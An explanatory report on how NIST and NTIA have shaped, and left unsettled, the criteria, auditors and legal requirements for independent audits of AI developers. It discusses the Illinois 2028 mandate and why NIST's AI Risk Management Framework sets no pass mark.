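# NIST, NTIA and the Writing of Audit Standards for AI Systems

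## What are NIST and NTIA, and what is an AI audit?

An AI audit checks an AI developer, or a system it has built, against stated requirements. The auditor gathers evidence, judges it and reports a finding. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first state mandate of its kind.

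It is unclear what rules those auditors will work from. Financial auditors have one set of published rules for what a company's accounts must show and another for how to test them. Nobody has yet written a generally accepted equivalent of either for AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* treated the 2028 start as a grace period of roughly a year and a half to build the expertise and infrastructure that the audits need. About thirteen months of that period remained in December 2026.

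The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) are agencies of the US Department of Commerce with largely different jobs. Between them, they have done much of the preliminary federal work that could inform such a standard.

### Two agencies without enforcement powers

NIST is the federal government's measurement laboratory. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and much of its work still fits that name. It keeps official time, calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and accredits testing laboratories. It also does a great deal of work on computer security, including maintaining a public database of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency has since retitled and updated, describes the agency's AI work as research, testing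 and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices.

None of that is regulation. NIST cannot license an AI company, inspect its offices or fine it. A NIST document becomes binding only when someone with the legal power to do so makes it binding. Congress has required federal agencies to follow NIST's security standards on their own computer systems. A state legislature could similarly require AI developers to follow NIST guidance, and a customer could require it by contract. Otherwise, a company may follow the guidance in full, in part or not at all.

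NTIA does less hands-on technical work than NIST. It advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, manages the radio frequencies that federal agencies use, and awards grants for broadband networks. The grants come with conditions, which give NTIA some leverage over the companies that accept them, but not over AI developers that take no grants. On AI audits, NTIA can consult the public and publish recommendations, but others have to act on them.

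Neither agency can use its ordinary powers to order a developer to submit to an audit, and the White House has not recently given NIST any more power. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, tells officials to design a way for the government to see the most capable models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified test of their cyber abilities. The lead agencies must consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. Developers who choose to take part would give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise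 any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit.

### One centre, three names

The part of NIST that works most closely with AI developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department set it up in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute tested new models and worked with companies on evaluation and standards, and both parties thought it important, according to Axios in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The name in that May 2025 headline never came into use. The following month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name.

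The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives Lutnick's reasons. He said that censorship and regulation had too long been justified as national security, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute had no power to limit anyone. The centre stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee on 10 June.

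The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), dates from about 30 September 2026. The President signed an order on federal wording on the 29th, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on the 30th, uses the new name. Older work keeps its older name, so NIST's list of the centre's news has items under all three.

The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Six tasks follow:

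- develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely foreign systems are spreading and where international competition stands;
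- assess the security holes and foreign influence that may come with adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
- work with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, on methods and on the evaluations themselves;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help to secure US dominance of international AI standards.

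This is the June 2025 list almost word for word, so the body's tasks did not change with its name. Auditing developers is not one of them. The first task comes closest, because a voluntary standard could be a standard for audits, and the second produces test results that an auditor might use. The sixth fits less easily with these two, because a body ordered to defend American technology against foreign regulation is in a slightly awkward position to write rules on how hard to examine the companies that make it.

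The centre reports directly to NIST's director. Leading companies voluntarily let it evaluate their most capable models before release. Its six teams cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships; none was hiring at the end of September 2026. When CAISI replaced AISI, Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in its *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority for its mission. Authority matters more for audits, because a larger budget would let the centre test more models but wouldn't stop a developer from turning it away.

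### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

"SI" replaces "AI" in NIST's publications in the autumn of 2026 because of a White House order issued on 29 September. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs executive agencies to write "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

The new term, "superintelligence" (SI), covers the same systems as the old one, "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in the US Code. The Code defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A program that screens loan applications fits that description. Giella explains that in the industry "superintelligence" typically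 means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but a NIST guideline on SI is not specifically about that.

Statutes and existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order also gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute, so the meaning could still change. An internal State Department cable exempted legal language and historical records from the new wording, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

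NIST has applied the term retroactively at least once. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), gives that name to an event held on 14 May, more than four months before the order. Later in November, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment, a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps a person with a task. But the agency's best-known document in the field, the AI Risk Management Framework, has kept its title.

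An auditor will have to work with both terms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses "artificial intelligence", and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using that term whatever the federal government does. Someone who consults a recent NIST guideline while checking a developer under state law will have one text about AI and another about SI, and can read the two terms as meaning the same thing.

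### Audits, evaluations and certificates

The terms for checking AI cause more confusion than the terms for AI itself, because people use "audit" for almost any outside look at a model. Suppose a developer has published a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The developer promises in the framework to test every new model, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

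The test is an evaluation, which measures how well the model does on a set of tasks. An audit of the same promise also covers the company's conduct. The auditor checks whether the company tested the version it later released, and whether the testers had enough time and a version of the model without the safeguards that would hide its abilities. If the score crossed the company's own danger line, the auditor also checks whether the company then did what it had said it would. The auditor can use the evaluation as evidence or repeat it, but the audit's finding is about whether the developer met the requirements.

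Those requirements are the audit criteria. The audit protocol is the written procedure for applying them. It specifies the scope of the audit, the criteria, the auditor's access, the evidence to collect, how to judge that evidence and the form of the report. One party can write the criteria and another the protocol. Without agreed criteria, two honest auditors could read the same test logs and reach opposite findings. One might pass the company because it kept its promise, while the other might fail it because the promise was too weak, and nobody could tell which auditor had made a mistake.

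Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements. An audit may lead to a certificate or only to a list of failures. In accreditation, an accreditor examines an auditor, laboratory or certifier and formally recognises it as competent to do a defined job. An accredited auditor may still find that a developer meets none of the requirements. Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for these procedures and covers any way of showing that something meets stated requirements.

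Who does the checking also matters. In a first-party check, the developer examines itself, perhaps through an internal audit team. In a second-party check, a customer examines its supplier. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both. Illinois wants third-party checks, though the developer hires the auditor.

A government tester can be a third party in some cases and a second party in others. CAISI looks like a third party when it tests a company's model before release. But NIST's news list also records an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluation at the point of purchase. In that case the government is the customer, so the same staff running the same tests would be making a second-party check.

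### The chain behind a safety mark

For an audit to be useful to people who took no part in it, four steps must happen in order. Someone writes the criteria, an auditor applies them, an accreditor vouches for the auditor, and then a law or a buyer relies on the result.

The power strip under an office desk has been through all of this. A private non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, publishes the American safety standard for power strips, which includes tests of how hot the strip gets under load and whether the cord survives a hard pull. A testing laboratory, such as Intertek, takes samples from the manufacturer and tests them against the standard. If they pass, the manufacturer may print the laboratory's mark on the product, and the laboratory's inspectors later visit the factory to check that new strips match the samples. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal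 regulator of workplace safety, decides which laboratories may do this work after reviewing their equipment, staff and independence from manufacturers. OSHA's workplace rules generally require employers to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved. The office manager who buys the strip can simply look for the mark without knowing anything about insulation.

Without the standard, a buyer could learn from the mark only that one laboratory was satisfied, for its own reasons. Without OSHA's recognition of laboratories, a manufacturer could shop around for the most lenient one, or start its own. Few manufacturers would pay for the tests if no law or buyer required the mark.

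In this case, a private body writes the criteria, private laboratories apply them, and the government supplies the last two links in the chain. NIST has no formal role. Other industries divide the work differently, and the chain does not determine who should do each part for AI.

Illinois has a law that will rely on AI audits, although no one has yet agreed on the criteria for them. Many people already evaluate models and could serve as auditors. NIST could in principle supply the criteria, and it might also be suited to accrediting the auditors, since it already accredits laboratories in other fields. Setting up this system would be harder for AI models than it was for power strips. Laboratories have measured heat and current for well over a century, and power strips from the same production line are very similar. Developers replace their leading models within months, and there is no settled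 measure for some of the properties an auditor would most want to check, such as whether a model would behave in the field as it did in the test.

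## What did NTIA propose for AI audits, and what became of it?

In March 2024, NTIA recommended that federal agencies help write guidelines for AI audits and require independent audits of some high-risk systems. By December 2026, the country had neither an accepted federal guideline nor a general federal requirement. Illinois has passed its own audit requirement, and NIST has published guidance on parts of the testing. NTIA has mostly returned to its work on broadband, though President Trump has given it an AI task that could cost states money if the administration objects to their AI laws.

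### The consultation

NTIA began with a request for comment, a public notice that US agencies use to collect views on a policy question. It published the notice on 13 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The notice contained 34 questions about how to hold the makers and users of AI systems responsible for harm. NTIA particularly wanted to know which policies would help AI audits, assessments and certifications develop.

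*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), whose principal author was Ellen Goodman and which NTIA staff helped draft, says that NTIA received more than 1,440 comments and that an employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves. Nearly half of these people were alarmed that companies were training AI on copyrighted work without the owners' consent or without paying or crediting them.

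Another 175 or so came from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Industry sent 48% of these, advocacy groups 37%, and universities and other research bodies 15%. Most of the arguments about audits that Goodman cites come from this smaller group, so they reflect what companies, unions and campaigners wanted more than they reflect public opinion.

### The accountability chain

The report's central idea is a three-step chain. A developer discloses information about its system, keeps proper records and lets outsiders examine it. Evaluators use that information to test or audit the system. Their findings then lead to consequences: a regulator may act, customers may go elsewhere, or someone the system has harmed may sue.

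Each link depends on the others. If a company publishes the details of its training data but nobody examines them, nobody has held the company to account. Much the same is true of an audit that no regulator, customer or court uses.

NTIA's chain starts with information and has no separate link for criteria, unlike the chain behind a power strip's safety mark, which starts with someone writing them. Goodman does repeatedly bring up the lack of standards. An auditor with full access to a model still needs criteria to know what would count as a failure. In a 2024 speech, NTIA held up financial auditing, which has both accepted accounting practices and accredited auditors, as the kind of system to build for AI.

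The report's last chapter, which the agency also posted separately as NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024), asks the federal government to do eight things:

1. Work with outside groups on guidelines for AI audits and auditors.
2. Improve and standardise what companies disclose about their systems.
3. Study how liability law applies to AI and, where needed, add to it.
4. Invest in the people, data, computing power and access tools that evaluators need.
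5. Support research into testing, into access for evaluators and into ways to trace AI-made content.
6. Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems, as needed.
7. Build up the government's ability to handle AI risks that cut across industries, which could include keeping a national registry of audits.
8. Require federal suppliers, contractors and grantees to manage their AI soundly.

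### What an auditor would check

At a minimum, NTIA wanted auditors to be able to check a company's claims that its system suits its purpose, performs as advertised and has the controls the company describes. This is the easier kind of audit because the answer is often yes or no, and consumer protection law already lets regulators punish false claims. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, wanted audits to stay close to yes-or-no questions because auditors might be liable for false assurance.

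But a company can pass such an audit by promising very little. NTIA therefore wanted auditors to also apply substantive criteria that did not depend on the company's claims, and wanted a broad range of interested groups to help set those criteria.

Goodman writes that such an audit should cover the quality and origin of the data, and whether the company monitors the system after release and fixes new risks. The auditor would check that someone in the company with real authority, and no direct part in building or running the system, had reviewed it, and that the records were good enough for an outsider to answer all these questions. The auditor would also ask whether the company had reduced the risks "to a sufficient degree".

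That last item is the hardest, because the report sets no figure for it. Goodman explained that a technical standard might not set one either, because it can give a method for measuring a risk without fixing the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, gave the example of a bias audit, where someone has to make a value judgement about how far a system's performance may vary by race or sex before it counts as biased. Goodman concluded that separate legal or regulatory requirements have to set such limits. On this view, a measurement agency like NIST could write much of an audit standard but would need a legislature or regulator to set the pass mark.

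Until standards could be agreed, NTIA wanted auditors to disclose their methods and explain how they judged their own independence, so that others could check their work. The accounting firm PwC had warned in its comment that "audit" means little without accepted standards, because readers cannot tell how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the finding gives.

### Who would do it, and with what access

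NTIA thought that auditors might need certification to show that they were competent, independent and able to keep sensitive information safe. It did not choose a certifier or settle how strict the independence rules should be. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that a company choosing its own auditor may avoid the rigorous ones. Strict rules would help with that, but they would also shrink an already small pool of auditors. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, told NTIA that only a few people and organisations could audit the most advanced models.

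How much access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor checking whether a hiring program discriminates unlawfully may need to see only its inputs and outputs. Testing how much damage criminals could do with a powerful language model requires more access. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was then testing models for dangerous abilities, argued that auditors should be able to do whatever a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. It also pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which keeps a team inside each of the city's major banks.

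Goodman saw three main risks in opening models up like this: researchers might face lawsuits for breaking a company's terms of service or infringing copyright, trade secrets might leak, and the data might expose people's private information. Commenters suggested legal protection for research into AI risks, and software interfaces that give researchers more access the more they are trusted. The report recommended that the government clarify how much access evaluators need and what safeguards should go with it, but did not answer either question.

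NTIA also recommended help for auditors and red-teamers, the outside researchers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both groups were short of data and computing power, and Anthropic noted that most of the talent worked inside private AI companies. Some companies might also make red-teamers sign non-disclosure agreements, which would keep their findings from the public. NTIA proposed training, prizes and bounties, and asked Congress to establish and fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared federal pool of computing power and data.

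### Should audits be compulsory?

NTIA proposed that agencies require audits of some high-risk AI systems, both before and after release. Agencies would use their existing powers or seek new ones.

The agency did not define "high-risk". Its head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that the term would mean different things in different sectors, according to Axios (2024). Defining the term by sector works reasonably well for a program that does one job, such as screening loan applications, but is much less helpful for a general-purpose model, which may be used to write code for one customer and advise patients for another. Goodman acknowledged that it is difficult to label a system high-risk without reference to a specific use.

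Commenters disagreed about what the government should require. The AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, wanted mandatory audits. Anthropic wanted mandatory adversarial testing before release, with NIST or researchers having access to the models. PwC, which sells audits, proposed that companies disclose any outside checks or state that they had done none. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable preferred voluntary measures. OpenAI supported voluntary commitments on testing before release but also favoured licences for the most capable future models. BSA, a software trade group, suggested requiring companies to assess their own systems.

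Some of the strongest supporters of regulation also distrusted audits. The campaign groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argued that rules built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the largest companies and overburden small ones. They wanted companies to prove their products were not harmful.

Goodman gives percentages for the comments on copyright and privacy, but for this argument says only that "many" took one side, "others" took the other, and "plenty" were in between. The report therefore shows the arguments but not which side had more support.

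The commenters also split over whether anyone could do a proper audit yet. The HR Policy Association, which represents heads of human resources, said there were no mature, accepted standards for judging bias. TechNet, a technology trade group, called mandatory outside audits premature, and the software company Databricks thought there were too few capable auditors. Other groups thought these gaps called for mandatory standards. Open MIC, which works with shareholders, warned that without them companies could use audits to look responsible without making any real effort.

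NTIA accepted that the field was immature and that it might not be feasible to require audits of every high-risk system. It suggested delaying the start of any requirement. But it thought a requirement would help the field mature faster, because people would have a reason to train as auditors and settle on methods. Companies were already buying audits while the standards were still being developed, so waiting for the standards would not have stopped weak audits.

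### Developers or auditors?

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, objected on the day the report came out. Hodan Omaar, a policy manager there, called it "a mixed bag" in the center's statement. Omaar thought that companies could use guidance on what to disclose and that regulators needed better tools and data, but saw regulation as the problem. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes Omaar's argument that the United States should encourage businesses to hire more developers and engineers, and "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers." Omaar added that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology.

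In its comment on the original notice, the Center for Data Innovation (2023) did not oppose audits as such, but said they should focus on the parts of a model most likely to cause harmful errors and should not require an explanation for every decision.

Goodman had already encountered the cost argument in the comments, where the US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which could be a serious burden for a small firm. Goodman proposed limiting compulsory audits to high-risk systems and making them cheaper, for example by building on checks that companies already do and sharing the cost of developing standards. The report also argues that good evaluation can help AI development, because customers are more willing to buy a system they have reason to trust.

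Omaar's objection is strongest against a broad rule that would cover thousands of ordinary businesses. It is much weaker against a rule for frontier developers, because the Chamber's figure is tiny compared with the billions of dollars they spend on their models. The claim that voluntary frameworks work better is harder to settle. A voluntary framework is easier to change, but companies can ignore it, and Goodman thought that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

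### What NTIA left open

NTIA left most of the technical work to NIST. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already told NIST to develop guidance on testing and evaluating AI, and NTIA's first recommendation relied on those tasks. NTIA also supported a NIST-led effort to standardise disclosures. Many commenters wanted companies to assess themselves using the AI RMF, NIST's voluntary risk framework. Most of Goodman's audit items match actions in the framework's playbook.

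NTIA left several decisions to others and set no dates. It named no agency to approve audit methods or certify auditors, and said the work on risks across industries could go to existing agencies or new ones. It took no position on whether fees from AI companies should fund any of this work. NTIA thought a healthy audit market might require holding auditors liable for bad work and protecting researchers from lawsuits, but it left the details to further study.

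Some of this was unavoidable because NTIA cannot give orders to other agencies. But it meant the plan depended heavily on an executive order, which the next president could cancel.

### What became of the audit recommendations

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than ten months after the report. NIST kept its general authority to work on AI, but no longer had the specific instructions that NTIA's first recommendation relied on.

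**Guidelines for audits.** NIST has continued part of this work. Its November 2026 draft on measuring how much a model helps a person with a task could give an auditor useful evidence. But the draft is guidance on an evaluation, so an auditor would still need criteria for judging the company's conduct.

**Certification of auditors.** The federal government has not set up a scheme to certify auditors of frontier developers. In 2025 two private international bodies, ISO and IEC, published a standard setting requirements for organisations that audit and certify companies' AI management systems. The standard, still in draft when Goodman was writing, covers auditors who check how a company organises its AI work, not whether a particular model is dangerous.

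Government testers have gained more access to AI models than independent ones. Leading companies let NIST's testing centre evaluate models before release, and Trump's June 2026 order also provides for early government access. Both arrangements are voluntary, and neither gives audit firms or universities any right of access.

NTIA's proposed support for auditors and red-teamers survives in part. The National Science Foundation had already launched a pilot of the shared research resource when the report came out, and in 2025 it invited proposals to run an operations centre for it. The resource serves AI research in general. The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had asked Congress to fund, continues as NIST's testing centre, with a new name and a different emphasis.

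Illinois took up NTIA's proposal for required audits, which will begin there in 2028. Its requirement covers large AI developers, whereas NTIA had proposed one based on high-risk systems and uses. NTIA had envisioned a similar delay before audits began.

The sceptics of 2023 were right that standards were not ready, and no accepted standard has emerged since then without a federal requirement. This is weak evidence for NTIA's view that auditors and standard-setters need a deadline, because the government also dropped the order that was supposed to speed up work on the standards. Illinois will be a better test because people now have a date to work towards.

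### NTIA since January 2025

NTIA has not continued its work on audits as a separate programme. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instead gave NTIA the job of bringing people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models, whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's most important AI task since then has come through its broadband grants.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It required NTIA to issue a notice linking some broadband money to whether a state has AI laws that the administration considers "onerous", as Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) explains. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with about $42 billion. After NTIA had approved most states' plans for building networks, roughly half remained,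 which states hoped to spend on other things, such as teaching people to use the internet.

The notice was due in March 2026. On 30 June, NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on it. Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI." If courts agreed with Matsui, the administration might be unable to enforce the condition. Until someone tests the condition in court, a state considering an AI law has to consider that it could lose the money.

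In September, NTIA offered some of the remaining funds for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and left other uses to later guidance (Roll Call, 2026, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*). The next day, the agency said this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). A bipartisan group of six senators was still pressing for it at the end of the month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

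Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's audit law six days after Roth's testimony. The law imposes the kind of requirement that NTIA recommended in 2024, but Illinois could lose broadband money if the administration decides that the law is onerous. NTIA has not announced what it would count as onerous, or whether an audit requirement would qualify.

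## Can a company be audited against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework?

A company cannot be audited directly against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The framework lists good outcomes, and each company chooses among them and decides how much risk to accept. Before an auditor could use it, someone would have to turn the outcomes into requirements, and would make most of the important decisions in doing so. The AI RMF is still the closest thing NIST has published to general criteria for AI companies, and many of NTIA's commenters wanted companies to use it to check themselves.

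### What Congress asked NIST to write

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The provision, now 15 U.S.C. § 278h–1, gave NIST two years to work with other public and private bodies on a "voluntary risk management framework". NIST had to provide guidelines and methods for building trustworthy AI systems, assessing whether a system is trustworthy and reducing its risks. It also had to define common terms such as safety, fairness and transparency. It could not require anyone to use a particular product.

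Congress did not ask NIST to set a pass mark for the framework. The same section of the law allows NIST to support research and voluntary standards on "auditing mechanisms" for AI, so NIST has had the power to work on audit methods since 2021 but has not been required to produce any.

NIST issued a request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Its staff also held many small meetings. The agency published the framework in late January 2023, a few weeks after the deadline.

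NIST took about two years to produce its voluntary framework. It would have to work nearly twice as fast to have audit criteria ready by January 2028, when the Illinois requirement starts, and companies would probably argue harder over criteria they could fail.

### Seven characteristics and 72 outcomes

The first half of the framework describes what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST names seven characteristics:

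- the system does its intended job, and does so consistently ("valid and reliable");
- it does not put people, property or the environment in danger;
- it resists attacks and recovers from failures;
- people can find out about it and hold someone responsible for it;
- people can understand how it works and what its output means;
- it protects personal privacy;
- it treats people fairly, and its makers keep harmful bias in check.

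NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other six characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that doesn't do its job can't be trustworthy however private or secure it is. The characteristics can conflict. A technique that protects people's privacy may make a system less accurate when there is little data, and a system whose decisions are easy to interpret may predict less well. NIST tells companies to resolve these conflicts openly and give their reasons, based on the values at stake in each case. It doesn't rank or weight the characteristics, so an auditor could not add up seven scores and compare the total with a minimum.

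The second half, called the Core, describes what a company should do. NIST divides the work into four functions, each function into categories, and each category into subcategories. A subcategory describes a desirable outcome in a sentence or two, such as the company having a way to inventory its AI systems.

| Function | What the company does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, gives people responsibility and trains them | 6 | 19 |
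| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, treats the risks and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

Govern applies to the whole company, while the other three functions can apply to one system at a time. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Govern, its executives take responsibility for decisions about that risk. Under Map, staff estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Under Measure, they test the model and show that the remaining risk is within the limit the company has set. Under Manage, someone decides whether the release should go ahead, and the company makes sure it can switch the model off if the model behaves in unintended ways.

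The framework's Core is a sensible way to organise the work, and a company that did everything in it would be much easier to audit than one that did none of it. Auditors need to read the term "third-party" carefully, because in the Core it usually means a supplier of software, data or models. The categories on third-party risk therefore deal with what the company buys from others and have little to do with independent auditors.

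### The Playbook and the profiles

NIST publishes an online companion to the framework, the AI RMF Playbook, which suggests practical actions for reaching the framework's outcomes. NIST planned to update the Playbook frequently and review readers' comments twice a year, which makes it easier to keep current than the framework. An auditor could find good ideas there about what evidence to look for, but a company that ignored a suggestion would not have broken any rule, because companies can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

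A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples, and a profile can also cover a technology that many industries share, such as large language models. A company can also write one profile of how it manages AI risk now and another of how it would like to manage it, then compare the two to find the gaps.

The comparison between a company's current and target profiles is the closest thing in the framework to an audit finding, but the company writes both profiles. If it sets a modest target, it will find few gaps, and NIST doesn't require a template that would force it to set a higher one.

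The profile most relevant to developers of leading models is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST published in July 2024. It adds suggested actions for 12 risks. An unofficial guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the risks, which include information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; confabulation, where a model makes up false statements; weaknesses in information security; data privacy; intellectual property; hateful or obscene content; harmful bias; and environmental impacts.

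An auditor can use the profile to see which dangers NIST thought a generative AI company should consider, but NIST still lets the company decide what test result should stop a release.

NIST is developing more profiles. In April 2026, it published a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, covering operators in energy, water and transport. Tech Jack Solutions, a trade blog, stressed that the note was neither a finished profile nor a formal update to the framework. According to the National Law Review, NIST has also written a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which combines the AI RMF with the agency's older cybersecurity framework. Profiles like these could eventually make the framework's outcomes specific enough to audit in a particular industry, if they included limits.

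### Why two auditors could disagree

Some of the framework would be fairly easy to audit. In 37 of the 72 subcategories, NIST asks the company to document something, such as its test methods, its staff's responsibilities or the limits of a system's knowledge. An auditor can check whether these documents exist.

A company can thoroughly document a weak test. To judge the test itself, an auditor needs to know what counts as good enough, but none of the framework's 72 subcategories contains a numerical limit. Under Measure 2.6, the safety subcategory, the company shows that the system is safe and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", which the company sets itself under Map 1.5.

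Two developers might each test whether their model will explain how to make a nerve agent, and find that it gives a useful answer to 4 requests out of 100. If the first had decided to tolerate up to 5 such answers and the second no more than 1, only the second would exceed its limit, although the models did equally well. The second developer would get the worse finding because it set a stricter limit, and it could avoid that finding next year by loosening the limit.

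NIST tells companies to follow any limits that already exist in law or in their industry, and otherwise to define a "reasonable" tolerance. Frontier developers have few existing limits to follow, so two auditors could disagree about whether a tolerance of 5 is reasonable or reckless without either misreading the framework.

NIST comes closest to setting a red line in a passage on unacceptable risk. Where severe harm is already happening or "catastrophic risks are present", the company should safely stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risks well enough. This could be a powerful rule, but NIST doesn't define when a catastrophic risk is present. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its model could help with a biological weapon, and the developer relies on filters to block such requests. A strict auditor might decide that the risk is present and work must stop,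 while a lenient one might decide that the filters already manage it.

Companies also don't have to adopt the whole framework. NIST lets them choose the categories and subcategories that suit their resources, and its *AI RMF Core* (2023) says the actions are not a checklist. A company could leave out the subcategory on outside assessors and still truthfully say it uses the AI RMF.

NIST deliberately set no pass mark. It wanted an "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" framework that organisations of any size or industry could use. The same document has to work for a small firm that compresses video and for a company whose models might help criminals, and no single limit would suit both. NIST also acknowledged in 2023 that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure many AI risks, and that laboratory results might not match what happens in real use, so a pass mark based on such tests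 would have had little value.

### Turning one outcome into a requirement

Measure 1.3 is the only subcategory that mentions independent assessors, so it is a good one to try turning into an audit criterion. Its desired outcome is that internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors" take part in regular assessments. The outcome also includes consulting users, outside experts and affected communities as far as the company's own risk tolerance makes this necessary.

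Nearly every important word is vague. "And/or" means a company can rely entirely on its own staff. "Regular" could mean every month or every three years. An assessor could be "involved" by running the tests or by attending one meeting.

A developer might release a model in June after an engineer from another team spent one afternoon in May reading the test results and suggested two changes. Nobody outside the company saw the model before then. One auditor could pass the developer because an internal expert who hadn't built the system took part in the assessment, while another could fail it because one afternoon isn't regular involvement. Neither the developer nor a critic could show which auditor was wrong.

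Someone who wanted a firm criterion for frontier developers might write this instead:

| Part of the criterion | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Before releasing a model, the developer has an independent assessor test it for every catastrophic risk named in the developer's frontier AI framework. It repeats this at least every six months while the model is in use. The assessor has not worked for the developer in the past two years, owns none of its shares and earns the same fee whatever the result. At least ten working days before release, the assessor sends a written report to the executive who will make the decision. That executive answers each recommendation in writing before approving the release. |
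| Evidence to collect | The contract and invoices; the assessor's signed declaration of interests; records that identify the version tested and the version released; the dated reports; the executive's answers; a private interview with the assessor. |
| Test for failure | The developer fails if a report is missing, late or silent on a named risk; if the assessor had a forbidden connection; if the developer released a different version without the assessor's written agreement that the results still applied; or if the executive approved the release before answering every recommendation. |

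Under this draft, both auditors would fail the developer in the example because no independent assessor tested its model, and both could cite the sentence the developer violated.

Making the criteria this firm has drawbacks. The periods of six months, two years and ten days were chosen for this illustration, and another drafter could defend different ones. More importantly, the draft removes the option of using internal experts, which NIST allowed and a small company may depend on. A developer could therefore fail the draft while still achieving the outcome that NIST described. An honest auditor would have to report that the developer had failed these particular criteria, because saying it had failed "the AI RMF" would be misleading.

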